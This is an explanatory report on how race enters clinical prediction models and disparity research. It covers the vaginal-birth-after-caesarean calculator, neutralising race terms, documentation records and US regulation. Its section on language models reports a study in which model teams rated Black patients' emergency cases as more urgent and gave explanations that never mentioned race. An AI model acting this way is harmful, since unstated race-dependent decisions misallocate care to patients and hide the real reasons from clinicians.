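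An estimate of d also needs a confidence interval. There were about seven times as many White patients as Black patients with Alzheimer's, so the standard error of the association would be roughly 2.7 times as large for Black patients, and most of the uncertainty in d would come from their estimate. Testing all 122 keywords at the usual 5% level would produce about six differences by chance, so the researchers would need a stricter threshold or a second set of patients.

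The knee researchers tested whether pain rose with the network's score differently between racial groups. They found no significant difference, which supports their use of one score for everyone. Kambara and colleagues suggest that future work could use SHAP interaction values, which measure how inputs act together. But they would have to add race as an input to find out whether income is related to diabetes differently in each racial group.

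Even a well-estimated interaction can hide differences within a racial category. Suppose a risk factor adds 30 points of risk for half of the Hispanic participants and 10 points for the other half, perhaps because their families come from different countries or arrived at different times. If it adds 20 points for White participants, the test will find no difference between the two groups. The Emory study had only 209 patients in its "Other" category, which combined American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people of more than one race. An average for such a category may not describe any of its members. Comparisons within one group, which Bell and colleagues recommend, can show which members are at risk and under what conditions.

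Smoking, pollution and treatment can change gene activity, so a racial difference in it need not be inherited. Yet differences that remain after adjustment are often taken to be biological, especially when the inputs are biological. *TILDA-X* used SHAP values to look for genes linked to lung cancer disparities between African American and European American patients. The data contained eight European Americans for every African American. The researchers trained their models to classify disease, not race, which they say avoids the imbalance. But the models still learned mostly from European American patients, so the genes they rely on may be a poorer guide to cancer in African Americans.

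To test whether social conditions explain an interaction, researchers should measure those conditions and see whether d shrinks when they add them to the model. To test whether ancestry explains it, they could use the genetic data in All of Us to compare Black participants with more and less African ancestry. This comparison would be confounded by skin tone, which is related to ancestry and affects how people are treated. A study of a specific gene variant would be easier to interpret, particularly among siblings, who can inherit different variants while growing up in the same home.

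## When a model made for one purpose is used for the other

A study of racial differences and a clinical calculator may use the same regression and records, so a number produced for one can easily end up in the other. Researchers who find that an outcome is less common in one racial group may add race to a calculator, and doctors then apply the group's average to individual patients. Developers may include race in a model to improve its predictions, then report race's importance score as a discovery about a racial group.

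### How a group difference became part of a patient's score

A woman who has had one caesarean can often choose between planning another and attempting a vaginal birth. She avoids an operation if the attempt succeeds, but if it fails she has an unplanned caesarean, which is riskier than a planned one.

The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a research group funded by the US National Institutes of Health, produced a calculator to help with this choice. *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007) describes the calculator's logistic regression, which was fitted to data from 7,660 women who had attempted a vaginal birth at 19 academic hospitals. Its six inputs were age, body mass index, ethnicity, any earlier vaginal birth, any vaginal birth since a caesarean, and whether the reason for the caesarean might recur.

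According to Consumer Reports, earlier research had found that attempts at vaginal birth after a cesarean succeeded more often among women who were white, married or privately insured. The developers dropped insurance and marital status but kept race and ethnicity. Being married doesn't change a woman's ability to give birth vaginally, and the association with race may also have social causes.

*Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the calculator gave Black and Hispanic women a chance of success 5 to 15 percentage points lower, on average, than White women with the same clinical history. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) gives a sample score of 48.2% with race and ethnicity included and 64.5% without them. If the race term accounts for the whole difference, it roughly halves the odds of success, from 1.82 to 0.93. Halving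 the odds would lower a 90% chance by only eight points, to 82%. The term therefore lowers the predicted chance most in the middle of the range, where the choice is least clear.

Many doctors also used a cut-off in that range. The MFMU Network had found that, among women who scored below 60%, those who attempted a vaginal birth had twice the complication rate of those who planned a caesarean. One clinic's policy was to offer an attempt only to women who scored above 63%. Kimani's sample patient would qualify only if the race term were left out.

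Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020, and recorded 14 appointments. One patient with a Hispanic mother and a White father would score 40% as Hispanic or 56% as White, so her doctor encouraged her to identify as White. A Black patient with a score of 25% said that her doctor told her they would schedule a caesarean, and mentioned her weight, age and race only when she pressed for reasons.

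These interviews show how the race term could affect a decision, but not how often it did. Rubashkin and colleagues conclude that the calculator led to fewer attempts at vaginal birth among minority patients, but showing this would require comparing them with similar patients whose doctors didn't use it. Overall rates don't show an obvious shortfall. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts* (Foley, Blee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of Black patients at one health system attempted a vaginal birth, compared with 34% of White patients. Black women might have attempted it even more often without the calculator, but these figures can't establish that.

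The calculator also included only one of several racial differences. *Racial disparity in the success and complications of vaginal birth* covers 25,005 patients with an earlier caesarean. Black women's attempts at vaginal birth failed slightly more often than other women's, but their risk of uterine rupture, a tear in the womb that can endanger mother and baby, was lower (0.6% compared with 1.1%). A Black patient who saw only her score would learn about the higher chance of failure but not the lower chance of rupture.

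*Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* reports that Black and Latina women had higher rates of severe complications after a planned caesarean than after a successful vaginal birth, while White women had similar rates after both. This comparison makes attempting a vaginal birth look safer than it is, because it leaves out failed attempts, and Black women with unplanned caesareans had the highest estimated rate of all. A woman choosing between a planned caesarean and an attempted vaginal birth needs to know the risks of each as well as her chance of success. Dunn and Levine, in *A Novel and Modern Calculator to Predict Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery* (2025), used the MFMU data to build a tool that also predicts uterine rupture and other complications. They do not list race among the predictors of success.

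### How the version without race performs

In 2021 the network published a new calculator that leaves out race and ethnicity and adds treated high blood pressure. Two hospitals have compared it with the old one.

| | Patients | AUC, 2007 version | AUC, 2021 version | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nittur and colleagues | 225 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 75% |
| Syed and colleagues | 457 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 76% |

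As the Boston admissions study showed, models with similar AUCs can still differ greatly for one racial group. Calibration, or how closely predictions match actual success rates, is more informative. *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version was better calibrated. In *Validation of a new calculator for predicting success of vaginal birth* (Nittur, Reyes and colleagues, 2024), the average prediction for Black and Hispanic patients rose from 60% to 69%, while 76% of them succeeded. With only 83 patients, the margin of error is about nine points, so the old prediction was clearly too low, but the new one may be right.

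The case is weaker for Black women considered separately. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports national success rates after the revision of 77.2% for White women, 75.0% for Hispanic women, 71.0% for Asian women and 67.0% for Black women. These rates aren't adjusted for medical history, but Black women's rate is about ten points below White women's, while Hispanic women's is only about two points below. If the new inputs don't account for the gap between Black and White women, the calculator may now overestimate Black women's chances of success.

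*Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2023) concludes from 910 attempts at an urban hospital that the old version underestimated Black and Hispanic women's chances. Most of those who succeeded had scores between 35% and 65%, but so did most of those who did not. Since 61% of the Black women succeeded, a score of about 60% would have been right for them on average. The paper grouped women by whether they succeeded, but checking calibration requires grouping them by score.

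The success rate may partly reflect how doctors treat patients, because an attempt "fails" when someone decides on a caesarean. In Foley and colleagues' data, "maternal status" was recorded more often for Black patients as the reason for ending an attempt, a category that includes exhaustion, a patient's wish to stop and uterine rupture. If doctors give up on labour sooner with Black women, an accurate calculator would predict a lower chance of success for them partly for that reason. A low score could also help cause the failure it predicts by making a doctor quicker to operate.

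Removing race from the calculator doesn't seem to have changed how often American women attempt or have vaginal births. Hikade and colleagues found no change in either national rate, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Foley and colleagues found that the odds of an attempt at their health system were 63% higher between June 2021 and June 2024 than between January 2017 and January 2020. But they had no comparison group, so something else that changed over those years could be responsible.

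The national result makes it unlikely that the race term was still keeping large numbers of women from trying by 2021. Some of the clinicians Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed had already stopped using the calculator or begun entering every patient as White. A national average could also hide a substantial effect at clinics with strict cut-offs.

### How an importance score becomes a claim about a group

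Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, used records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the northwestern United States. They trained explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each input and add the results together:

log odds of the outcome = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A reader can plot each curve f to see how the predicted risk changes with an input such as the mother's age. For race, the curve is a set of steps, one for each category. The researchers ranked the inputs by importance, meaning the average size of an input's contribution to the log odds in either direction.

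| Outcome | Cases | AUC | Rank of race among the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe complications for the mother | 2,262 | 0.700 | 5th of 49 |
| Shoulder dystocia (the baby's shoulder gets stuck) | 2,794 | 0.744 | 6th of 56 |
| Pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks | 2,919 | 0.767 | 8th of 29 |
| Stillbirth before labour | 610 | 0.710 | 2nd of 29 |

The paper presents these rankings as findings about risk factors. It also reports that, after correction for all the other inputs, American Indian and Alaska Native women and women of multiple races had the highest risk of severe complications, higher even than that of Black women. It notes that some of the error bars overlap.

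This result is hard to interpret because it is corrected for the model's other inputs, which include pre-eclampsia, a planned caesarean and a lack of prenatal care. If American Indian women have more complications because they get less prenatal care, the model will attribute that part of their risk to prenatal care and only the remainder to race. This is another example of the Table 2 fallacy, applied here to a curve instead of a coefficient.

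The importance score has a further problem, because it depends on how large each group is. Suppose there are two groups whose log odds differ by d, and the smaller one makes up a share p of the patients. If the model centres its contributions on zero, the importance of race is

2 × p × (1 − p) × |d|

With d = 0.5 at two hospitals, the importance of race is 0.05 at the one where the smaller group makes up 5% of patients and 0.24 at the one where it makes up 40%. Race would look five times as important at the second hospital, although the difference in risk between the groups is the same. Race can therefore rank low even when a small group faces a serious danger.

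Some of the results can't be about a racial group. Women whose race was missing from the record had among the highest predicted risks of shoulder dystocia, while women with no recorded ethnicity had the lowest risk on the ethnicity variable. Bosschieter and colleagues say the reason for the low risk is unclear. Missing entries may reflect which hospital a woman went to or how rushed the staff were, and the entries for named groups may carry similar information.

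To support the claim about American Indian women, researchers would start with each group's unadjusted rate of severe complications and its confidence interval. They could then compare women of the same age, without adjusting for pre-eclampsia or prenatal care. If they wanted to know how much of the gap arises through prenatal care, they would need a decomposition with that stated purpose. They would also have to check the race field, which is often wrong for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

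*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Low-Risk Unplanned Cesarean Birth* uses data from the same registry in a study designed around race. It includes only first-time mothers at term with a single, head-down baby, and excludes women who had a caesarean without labour. All the women compared could therefore have had an unplanned caesarean, the outcome being studied. The study also divides the "Asian" category into smaller groups, which developers of a prediction model would have little reason to do unless it improved accuracy.

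### Training with race and predicting without it

Bosschieter and colleagues also suggest a way to use one model for both purposes. Developers would train the model with race as an input, examine what it had learned about race, and then set the race curve to zero before doctors used the model. If developers instead deleted race before training, the model could use other inputs as proxies for it.

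An invented example shows how this would help. Half the women in a region live in poorer areas. Group B makes up 60% of the women in those areas and 20% of the women elsewhere. Living in a poorer area adds five percentage points to a woman's risk of a complication, and belonging to group B adds four, for reasons not recorded in the data.

| | True risk, group A | True risk, group B | Model trained without race | Model trained with race, then set to its average |
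|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer areas | 15% | 19% | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| Other areas | 10% | 14% | 10.8% | 11.6% |

The true difference between areas is five points, but the model trained without race estimates it at 6.6. The extra 1.6 points come from the larger share of group B in poorer areas, and the model also adds them to its predictions for women in group A who live there. The model trained with race estimates the difference correctly, and that estimate stays the same when developers neutralise the race term. Neighbourhood then no longer stands in for race, and anyone can see exactly what the developers removed.

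Neutralising the race term makes the model less accurate. The neutralised model underestimates risk in group B by 2.4 points on average and overestimates it in group A by 1.6. The model trained without race errs in the same directions, but by 2.0 and 1.3 points, because neighbourhood recovers some of the missing information. Neutralising the race term is meant to prevent this. If a hospital offers closer monitoring to women above a certain risk, underestimating risk in group B could cause more of those women to miss out.

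Developers must also decide what "zero" means. In the example it is the average contribution across all patients. Clinicians who entered everyone as White in the old birth calculator did something similar by hand, but used the White value instead of the average. That raises the scores of Black and Hispanic women and lowers nobody's, so if the scores were right on average before, they become too high on average.

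Several kinds of bias would remain after the change. Explainable boosting machines can include terms for pairs of inputs, such as race and body mass index, and developers would also have to remove the pairs that involve race and the separate curve for Hispanic ethnicity. When two inputs are as closely correlated as race and neighbourhood can be, training may split their shared contribution to the prediction arbitrarily, leaving part of the racial difference in the neighbourhood curve. Neutralising race also doesn't correct a biased label. For example, the paper's measure of severe complications includes blood transfusion, which depends partly on a doctor's decision.

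Bosschieter and colleagues did not test their proposal. The AUCs in the table above, and the good calibration they report at hospitals kept out of training, come from models that still use race. A hospital would need to measure calibration again, overall and in each racial group, before using a neutralised version.

### Race in a prompt to a language model

A calculator's developers know what question it will answer, but a general-purpose language model can get a different question with each prompt. If a user asks "Which complications of pregnancy are more common among Black women?", the answer should depend on race. "How soon should a doctor see this patient?" is not a question about race, even if the patient's record mentions that she is Black. The model answers both from the same training text, which may include studies of disparities, old textbooks and fourteen years of advice based on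 the first birth calculator. A group difference described in any of these could affect its answer about an individual.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this happens in emergency triage, the decision about which patients to see first. They took 120 real emergency cases and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's recorded race. Five language models rated each version's urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each model worked as a team of five copies, which answered separately, read one another's answers over two rounds and then made a joint decision. The researchers tried four arrangements of who could read whose answers, and ran each model three times in each arrangement, for a total of 60 runs.

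The average decision was more urgent for the Black version than for the White version in 57 of the 60 runs, and no different in the other three. The runs all used the same 120 cases, so they are not independent, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the pattern was consistent across five models.

The effect is small. For each combination, the average gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to one patient in 20 moving up a level. The models' ordinary errors were much larger. Working alone, they differed from the triage level in the patient's record by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average.

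The models' separate first answers show individual decisions more clearly. Changing the race changed the triage level in 574 of 7,200 comparisons, or 8%. Some of these changes would have occurred anyway, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but random changes should give each version the more urgent rating equally often. The Black version got the more urgent rating 462 times and the White version 112 times. The excess of 350, about 5% of all comparisons, is a better estimate of the effect of race than the full 8%.

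Wang and colleagues' main results compare Black and White versions, although they also prepared a version with no race. These comparisons don't show whether "Black" raises urgency, "White" lowers it, or both.

Wang and colleagues compare their results with those of Young and Matthews (2026), who audited single models in emergency triage. In that audit, changing the patient's race altered about 12% of the strongest model's decisions, and roughly twice as many changed in one direction as in the other. In Wang and colleagues' own study, that ratio ranged from 2.4 to 9. They also cite Omar and colleagues (2025), who varied only the patient's description in emergency cases and found that language models steered marginalised patients towards more urgent or more invasive care.

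Telling the team to be fair when it made its joint decision, or removing every mention of race at that point, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels. The earlier answers had already turned race into ordinary-looking numbers, which the researchers call "laundering". Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any copy read it eliminated the gap by definition and barely changed accuracy, as judged by the recorded triage levels of 60 patients. By that measure, the race label had added almost nothing of value for this task.

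### When a changed answer is a mistake

Wang and colleagues argue that the extra urgency is harmful even though it appears to favour Black patients. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient forward makes another wait, and needless tests and admissions carry risks. They also object that care then depends on who patients are rather than on what they need.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. Swapping the race label shows that the model's answer depends on race, but the correct answer could depend on it too. For example, a nurse who allows for the pulse oximeter's larger error in Black patients might reasonably treat a Black patient with a borderline reading as more urgent. The recorded triage levels can't show whether the correct answer depends on race, because both versions of a case have the same recorded level. Those levels are also nurses' decisions,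 which could have been biased.

If the models were correcting for the oximeter, the gap should appear mostly in patients with borderline oxygen readings and not in those with a sprained ankle. The models' explanations should also mention the correction. When the researchers had two of the models write out their reasons, the joint decision differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. A nurse can't check an unstated reason, so in practice the hospital should treat these changes as errors.

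A better test would use patients' outcomes. Researchers could give a model real cases with only race removed, then compare how Black and White patients it rated equally urgent fared. If a larger share of the Black patients needed intensive care within a day, the rating without race would be underestimating their risk, and an adjustment might be justified until someone found the cause. If the two groups fared equally well, moving Black patients up the queue would be a mistake.

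The same test could be run on a language model's advice about vaginal birth after a caesarean, except that here a lower success rate among Black women might be real. It would still be a poor reason to discourage a patient if it resulted from doctors ending labour too soon. A woman who asks about her own chances needs an answer based on her medical history, together with the risks of each option. The racial comparison is necessary for researchers studying why Black women's attempts fail more often, and they should expect part of the explanation to be the care women receive during labour.

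## Choosing, justifying and recording the role of race

The first birth calculator's developers dropped marital status but kept ethnicity, although nobody had shown that either caused the result. A written reason for each choice would have let readers question the difference. Instead, it took fourteen years for the network to replace the equation.

Were and colleagues ask developers to address the role of race deliberately and offer points to consider, but they don't provide a form to fill in. Someone outside the team has to be able to check the decision, and to do that they need to know which question the model is used to answer, why race has its role, what evidence supports that choice and what would change it.

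### Deciding for a non-race question

Developers of the mortality model could start by writing down what race would stand for in it. They might suspect that Black patients die sooner than their blood results would predict because these patients find it harder to see a doctor after leaving hospital. The developers can test this by including each patient's recent family doctor visits in the model. If the predictions then match Black patients' actual death rate, the model doesn't need race as an input. If a gap remains, the developers should record that they don't know its cause, rather than explain it with a conjecture, as happened with muscle in the kidney equation.

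A direct measure helps only if the hospital has it when the model runs. Family wealth might well predict survival better than race does, but few admission records include it. Were and colleagues add that a poorly recorded new input can introduce noise into the model.

The developers also have to state which decision the model will inform, because the same loss of accuracy can matter more for one use than for another. Ladin and colleagues describe a lifestyle programme offered to the quarter of patients with prediabetes at highest risk. By their figures, Black patients would make up 51% of that group under a race-aware model and 31% under a race-unaware one. A doctor advising one patient has no fixed number of places to fill, so leaving out race would matter only if it changed the advice.

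The record should next give results for each racial group, including groups with too few patients to support firm conclusions. With 30 patients, the margin of error on a death rate can reach 18 percentage points, so the record should state that nobody has properly tested the model for a group that small. If a model performs poorly for a group, Ladin's panel wants developers to look for a remedy or warn users.

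An overall figure can also hide errors that rise in one group and fall in another. In the colorectal cancer study, adding race led to more missed recurrences and fewer false alarms among White patients, and the reverse among everyone else. Developers need to say which error does more harm and who will be affected by it. Were and colleagues want developers to consult the affected groups and resolve conflicts by consensus, but don't say what to do if consensus fails.

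Here is a record for the mortality model at an invented hospital.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is this patient to die within a year? The hospital wants the answer for every patient. |
| Decision | Doctors offer a palliative-care consultation when the risk exceeds 50%. The clinic can see everyone they refer. |
| What race would stand for | Probably low income and poor access to follow-up care. The team has no evidence of a biological cause. |
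| Direct measures | Visits to a family doctor in the past year and neighbourhood deprivation. Staff have both at admission. |
| Label | Death within a year, from the state register. The team checked a sample from each group for missed deaths. |
| Results by group | Among patients with an average predicted risk of 50%, 57% of Black patients and 49% of White patients died. With the direct measures added, the figures were 52% and 50%. The margin of error for Black patients is five points. The test had too few American Indian patients to judge. |
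| Who bears the errors | A patient with too low a score may miss a consultation. A patient with too high a score may face a distressing conversation too soon. |
| Role of race | Audit variable, not an input. Adding race to the final model would change three recommendations in 1,000. |
| Review | Every year, and before any new use. The team will reconsider race if the clinic runs short of appointments. |

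The label, death, needs an entry even though it seems hard to misrecord. If the hospital fails to match some of one group's deaths to its records, perhaps because names are spelled inconsistently, the model will underestimate that group's risk.

If 57% of Black patients had still died after the team added the direct measures, Ladin's conditions could have justified using race as an input until someone found the cause. Whether or not race is an input, the hospital has to keep the race field in its records so that it can repeat the audit the following year.

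### Deciding for a question about race

Researchers need a reason to compare racial groups beyond having a race field in their database. The reason may be practical, such as choosing between two programmes, or scientific, such as testing two explanations. Were and colleagues would also ask whether the work meets a pressing need of the groups it concerns.

Researchers must then describe the race data in enough detail for others to judge the comparison. Were and colleagues recommend a dataset "nutrition label", a standard summary of what the dataset contains, what is missing and how it compares with more reliable data. For race, the label should describe the characteristics of each group. They also recommend a history of the data from its origin to its current form, which would show, for instance, if a hospital had merged two categories ten years earlier.

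Their example of a question about race was how cancer risk factors and outcomes differ by race. A hypothetical health department studying colorectal cancer might write this record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much more often do Black patients than White patients die within five years of diagnosis? How much of the gap comes from late diagnosis? |
| Reason | The department can pay for earlier diagnosis or better treatment, and the answer would help it choose. |
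| How clinics recorded race | Patients answered a form with the 1997 categories. 6% gave no answer. Patients who chose more than one race form a separate group. |
| Adjustment in the main result | Age and sex, because the department does not count differences due to them as unfair. |
| Left unadjusted | Stage at diagnosis, income and hospital, because the disparity may arise through them. |
| Second analysis | Estimate Black patients' death rate if they had the same mix of stages as White patients. |
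| Explanations the design can tell apart | Differences linked to stage at diagnosis and differences among patients at the same stage. |
| Explanations it cannot tell apart | Cost, distance, mistrust and missed symptoms as reasons for late diagnosis. |
| Use in patient care | None. Nobody should copy the race coefficient into a calculator. |

Suppose Black and White patients have the same ages and share of women, and doctors find 70% of White patients' cancers early but only 55% of Black patients'. Among White patients, 20% of those diagnosed early and 60% of those diagnosed late die within five years. Among Black patients, the figures are 23% and 63%. Overall, 32% of White patients and 41% of Black patients die within five years, a gap of nine percentage points. If Black patients had White patients' mix of stages, 35% would die. By this calculation, six points of the gap are linked to stage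 at diagnosis and three are not.

The six points may be partly an illusion, so they may not justify spending most of the money on earlier diagnosis. If a test finds a tumour two years sooner and the patient still dies on the same day, survival after diagnosis is two years longer although the patient gained nothing. Earlier diagnosis would therefore raise five-year survival even if it did no good. The department should also compare deaths from colorectal cancer per 100,000 people in each group, because the date of diagnosis does not affect that figure.

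Were and colleagues also recommend comparisons within one group, which could then help explain the late diagnoses. For example, researchers could compare Black patients who live near a screening clinic with those who live far away. If distance made no difference, another clinic would be a poor use of the money.

### Where the guidance disagrees

The 31 items from Ladin's panel are the most specific guidance on reporting. The panel recommends that developers state how they obtained and defined race, explain why they considered it as an input, and describe the likely harms and benefits with reference to earlier models. Developers should also report performance by racial group or justify not doing so. The panel describes its advice to examine performance by race as new because two established guidelines for prediction models had not covered it. It also recommends that clinicians or health systems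 tell patients when a model uses race.

Were and colleagues cover more stages of a model's development and use, but in less detail. They ask whether the model is a priority for the groups it will affect, and call for an independent audit before deployment and continued monitoring afterwards. They are also stricter about using race as an input. As a general guideline, they would include it only when it can make a model fairer and developers clearly understand its role and meaning in the data.

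Ladin's panel does not require an understanding of what race represents for decisions about a patient's own care. It argues that extra risk with an unknown cause is as important to a decision as any other risk. If nobody knows what the race term in a heart equation represents, the equation could still meet the panel's conditions, but it would fail the test that Were and colleagues propose.

The panel's position is better for a patient who needs a decision today, because an underestimated risk can do harm whether or not anyone has explained it. But an unexplained race term can easily become permanent, so developers who use one should record what they don't know and set a date to review it.

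The sources also differ on equal performance. Were and colleagues report that a National Academies committee, in *Ending Unequal Treatment*, recommended that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ensure that tools and algorithms are equally valid and accurate for all people. Ladin's panel would not expect every measure to be equal, so "equally accurate" is too vague a standard unless it specifies the measure.

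Were and colleagues add the principle that efforts to achieve equality should "level up, and not level down". The separate colorectal models would fare badly by this principle because they narrowed a gap mostly by performing worse for White patients.

Runquist addresses hospital executives, who can usually accept or refuse a finished model but cannot retrain it. The article gives criteria for keeping "race or ancestry" as an input. Buyers should still demand a separate justification for each, because recorded race is a poor guide to ancestry. Runquist also acknowledges that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. Executives will therefore find it harder to judge a race term that mainly affects Asian or American Indian patients.

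Simply removing race from a model does not satisfy any of this guidance. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) call removal insufficient because historically biased data still influence the model.

Most of this advice concerns prediction, and Ladin's panel gives no instructions for explaining racial differences. For studying those differences, the National Academies' separate report on race and ethnicity in biomedical research is more relevant. It recommends that researchers define race, justify using it and measure the social and environmental conditions it may stand for.

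### What US law requires of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive money from HHS. A regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The HHS Office for Civil Rights (2025), in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, explains that the term covers any method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including neural networks and paper flowcharts. The duties fall on the hospital, doctor or insurer that uses the tool, not on the company that made it.

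The regulation generally forbids discrimination through the use of these tools. It also requires hospitals to make ongoing, reasonable efforts to identify tools that "employ input variables or factors that measure race" or another protected characteristic, as quoted in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. Hospitals must then make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each one. The general ban took effect in July 2024 and the duties to identify and mitigate in May 2025.

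In judging what is reasonable, the Office for Civil Rights expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. It also considers whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, what the vendor disclosed and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. To reduce the risk, a hospital could let staff override a tool, audit its results or tell patients about it. If it uses the old kidney equation, it could simply switch to the new one.

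In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule that contains this regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice listed the affected provisions. Section 92.210 is not among them, and according to the notice, the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS published another health technology rule in October 2026, but it amends different parts of the federal code.

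### A duty that depends on inputs

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, whether or not their results differ between groups. The cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is the best-known case of racial bias in a medical algorithm, but it did not use race as an input, so a hospital looking for tools that measure race would have missed it. The general ban would still apply, but it doesn't require a hospital to look for unequal results.

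Most clinical models use age, sex or both. The mortality model uses age, so a hospital would have to identify the model for that reason. The Office for Civil Rights describes the next duty as mitigating the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, which could be read to include racial discrimination. But it also says that an input such as age may not need extensive mitigation, so a hospital could record that the model uses age for good clinical reasons and never compare the model's results by race.

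The office's examples include the pulse oximeter, which does not use race as an input. The office says that hospitals may need to allow for the device's errors by training staff to consider other signs of breathing trouble. A cautious hospital would therefore also audit tools that do not use race. The letter dates from January 2025, ten days before a new administration took office, so it may be a poor guide to how HHS now enforces the rule.

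The office also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with the race entered. Wang and colleagues used the same test on language models in emergency triage. The test can reveal a hidden race input, but the cost model would have passed because that model had no race field to change.

A changed output also doesn't prove that a tool discriminates. The letter says that a hospital using the old kidney equation must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients entered as Black don't lose referrals they would have received if entered as non-Black. If HHS applied the same reasoning to every tool, any race input that caused someone to lose a service would be a risk to mitigate. But Ladin's panel would allow race only where it can change some decisions, so an input that meets this condition could also attract HHS's attention.

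The regulation does not ban race as an input, and the office accepts that mitigation may vary with a tool's purpose. A hospital that keeps a race-aware model would be in a stronger position if it could show calibration by group, the direct measures it tried and why it rejected a race-unaware version. The regulation's duties do not apply to the cancer study as long as it only informs research, but they would apply if a hospital used its findings to guide care.

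### Vendors will soon have to disclose less

Hospitals often depend on vendors to tell them what a model uses. Since January 2025, federally certified health records software that offers a predictive tool has had to provide users with 31 pieces of information about that tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the tool's developer and funder, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks and how well it performs. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

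HHS is ending both requirements. On October 26, 2026, its health technology office, ONC, finalised the HTI-5 rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule eliminates the "model cards" containing this information. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as much less sweeping than the version proposed in December 2025, but it kept the proposal to eliminate model cards.

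The disclosure requirements still formally applied in early December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, except for a few changes delayed until January 1, 2027. Vendors will therefore be free of the requirements by the new year.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC justified the proposal partly on the grounds that model cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. Even if few doctors have opened a model card during an appointment, the cards could help the staff who buy and audit models. Certified software must still support predictive tools, so hospitals would continue to receive these tools, but with less information about them.

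The change leaves a mismatch between two federal rules. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool measures race, but the certification programme will no longer require the vendor to explain the tool. Hospitals can demand the information in their contracts, and Runquist supplies sample clauses. The Office for Civil Rights suggests preferring vendors that disclose their inputs. A large hospital chain may be able to secure these terms, but a rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to run its own tests. Were and colleagues note that institutions serving disadvantaged groups are less likely to be able to monitor models. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that treat many poor patients.

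### What limits research on racial differences

A study of racial differences needs data on race, although a hospital can run a race-unaware model without collecting it. In the United States, delays to the new federal categories and the proposal to drop race from the census threaten both the records and the population counts. Some other countries restrict collection by law. Ladin and colleagues cite France and the Netherlands, and note that such laws impede both the study of racial disparities and attempts to remedy them.

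These restrictions can also hinder auditing. Tsalidis and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be as representative, complete and free of errors as possible. A hospital that cannot record race will struggle to show that its data represent each racial group. It could audit by country of birth or neighbourhood instead, but would miss racial differences among people born in the same country or living in the same area.

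JAMA and its sister journals ask authors to report who identified participants' race, which categories they used and why they assessed race at all. *Nature* updated its advice on reporting race and ethnicity in 2023. These rules expose weak data without preventing anyone from studying disparities. Researchers using an old hospital database may not be able to tell whether patients or clerks filled in the race field, and readers need to know that before they trust a small difference between groups.

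Funding has become a more serious obstacle in the United States. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health cancelled hundreds of research grants, including many on health disparities. A federal judge ruled in June that the cancellations were unlawful, but in August the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold the money while the case continued. Interruptions are especially damaging to studies that follow patients over time. If the colorectal cancer study lost its funding after three years, it could not measure deaths within five years.

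Hospitals will pay for a mortality model because they can use its predictions, but few customers will pay for an estimate of a racial gap. Research on racial differences therefore depends heavily on public funding. Developers who want to replace race in their prediction models also need this research to learn which conditions to measure directly.
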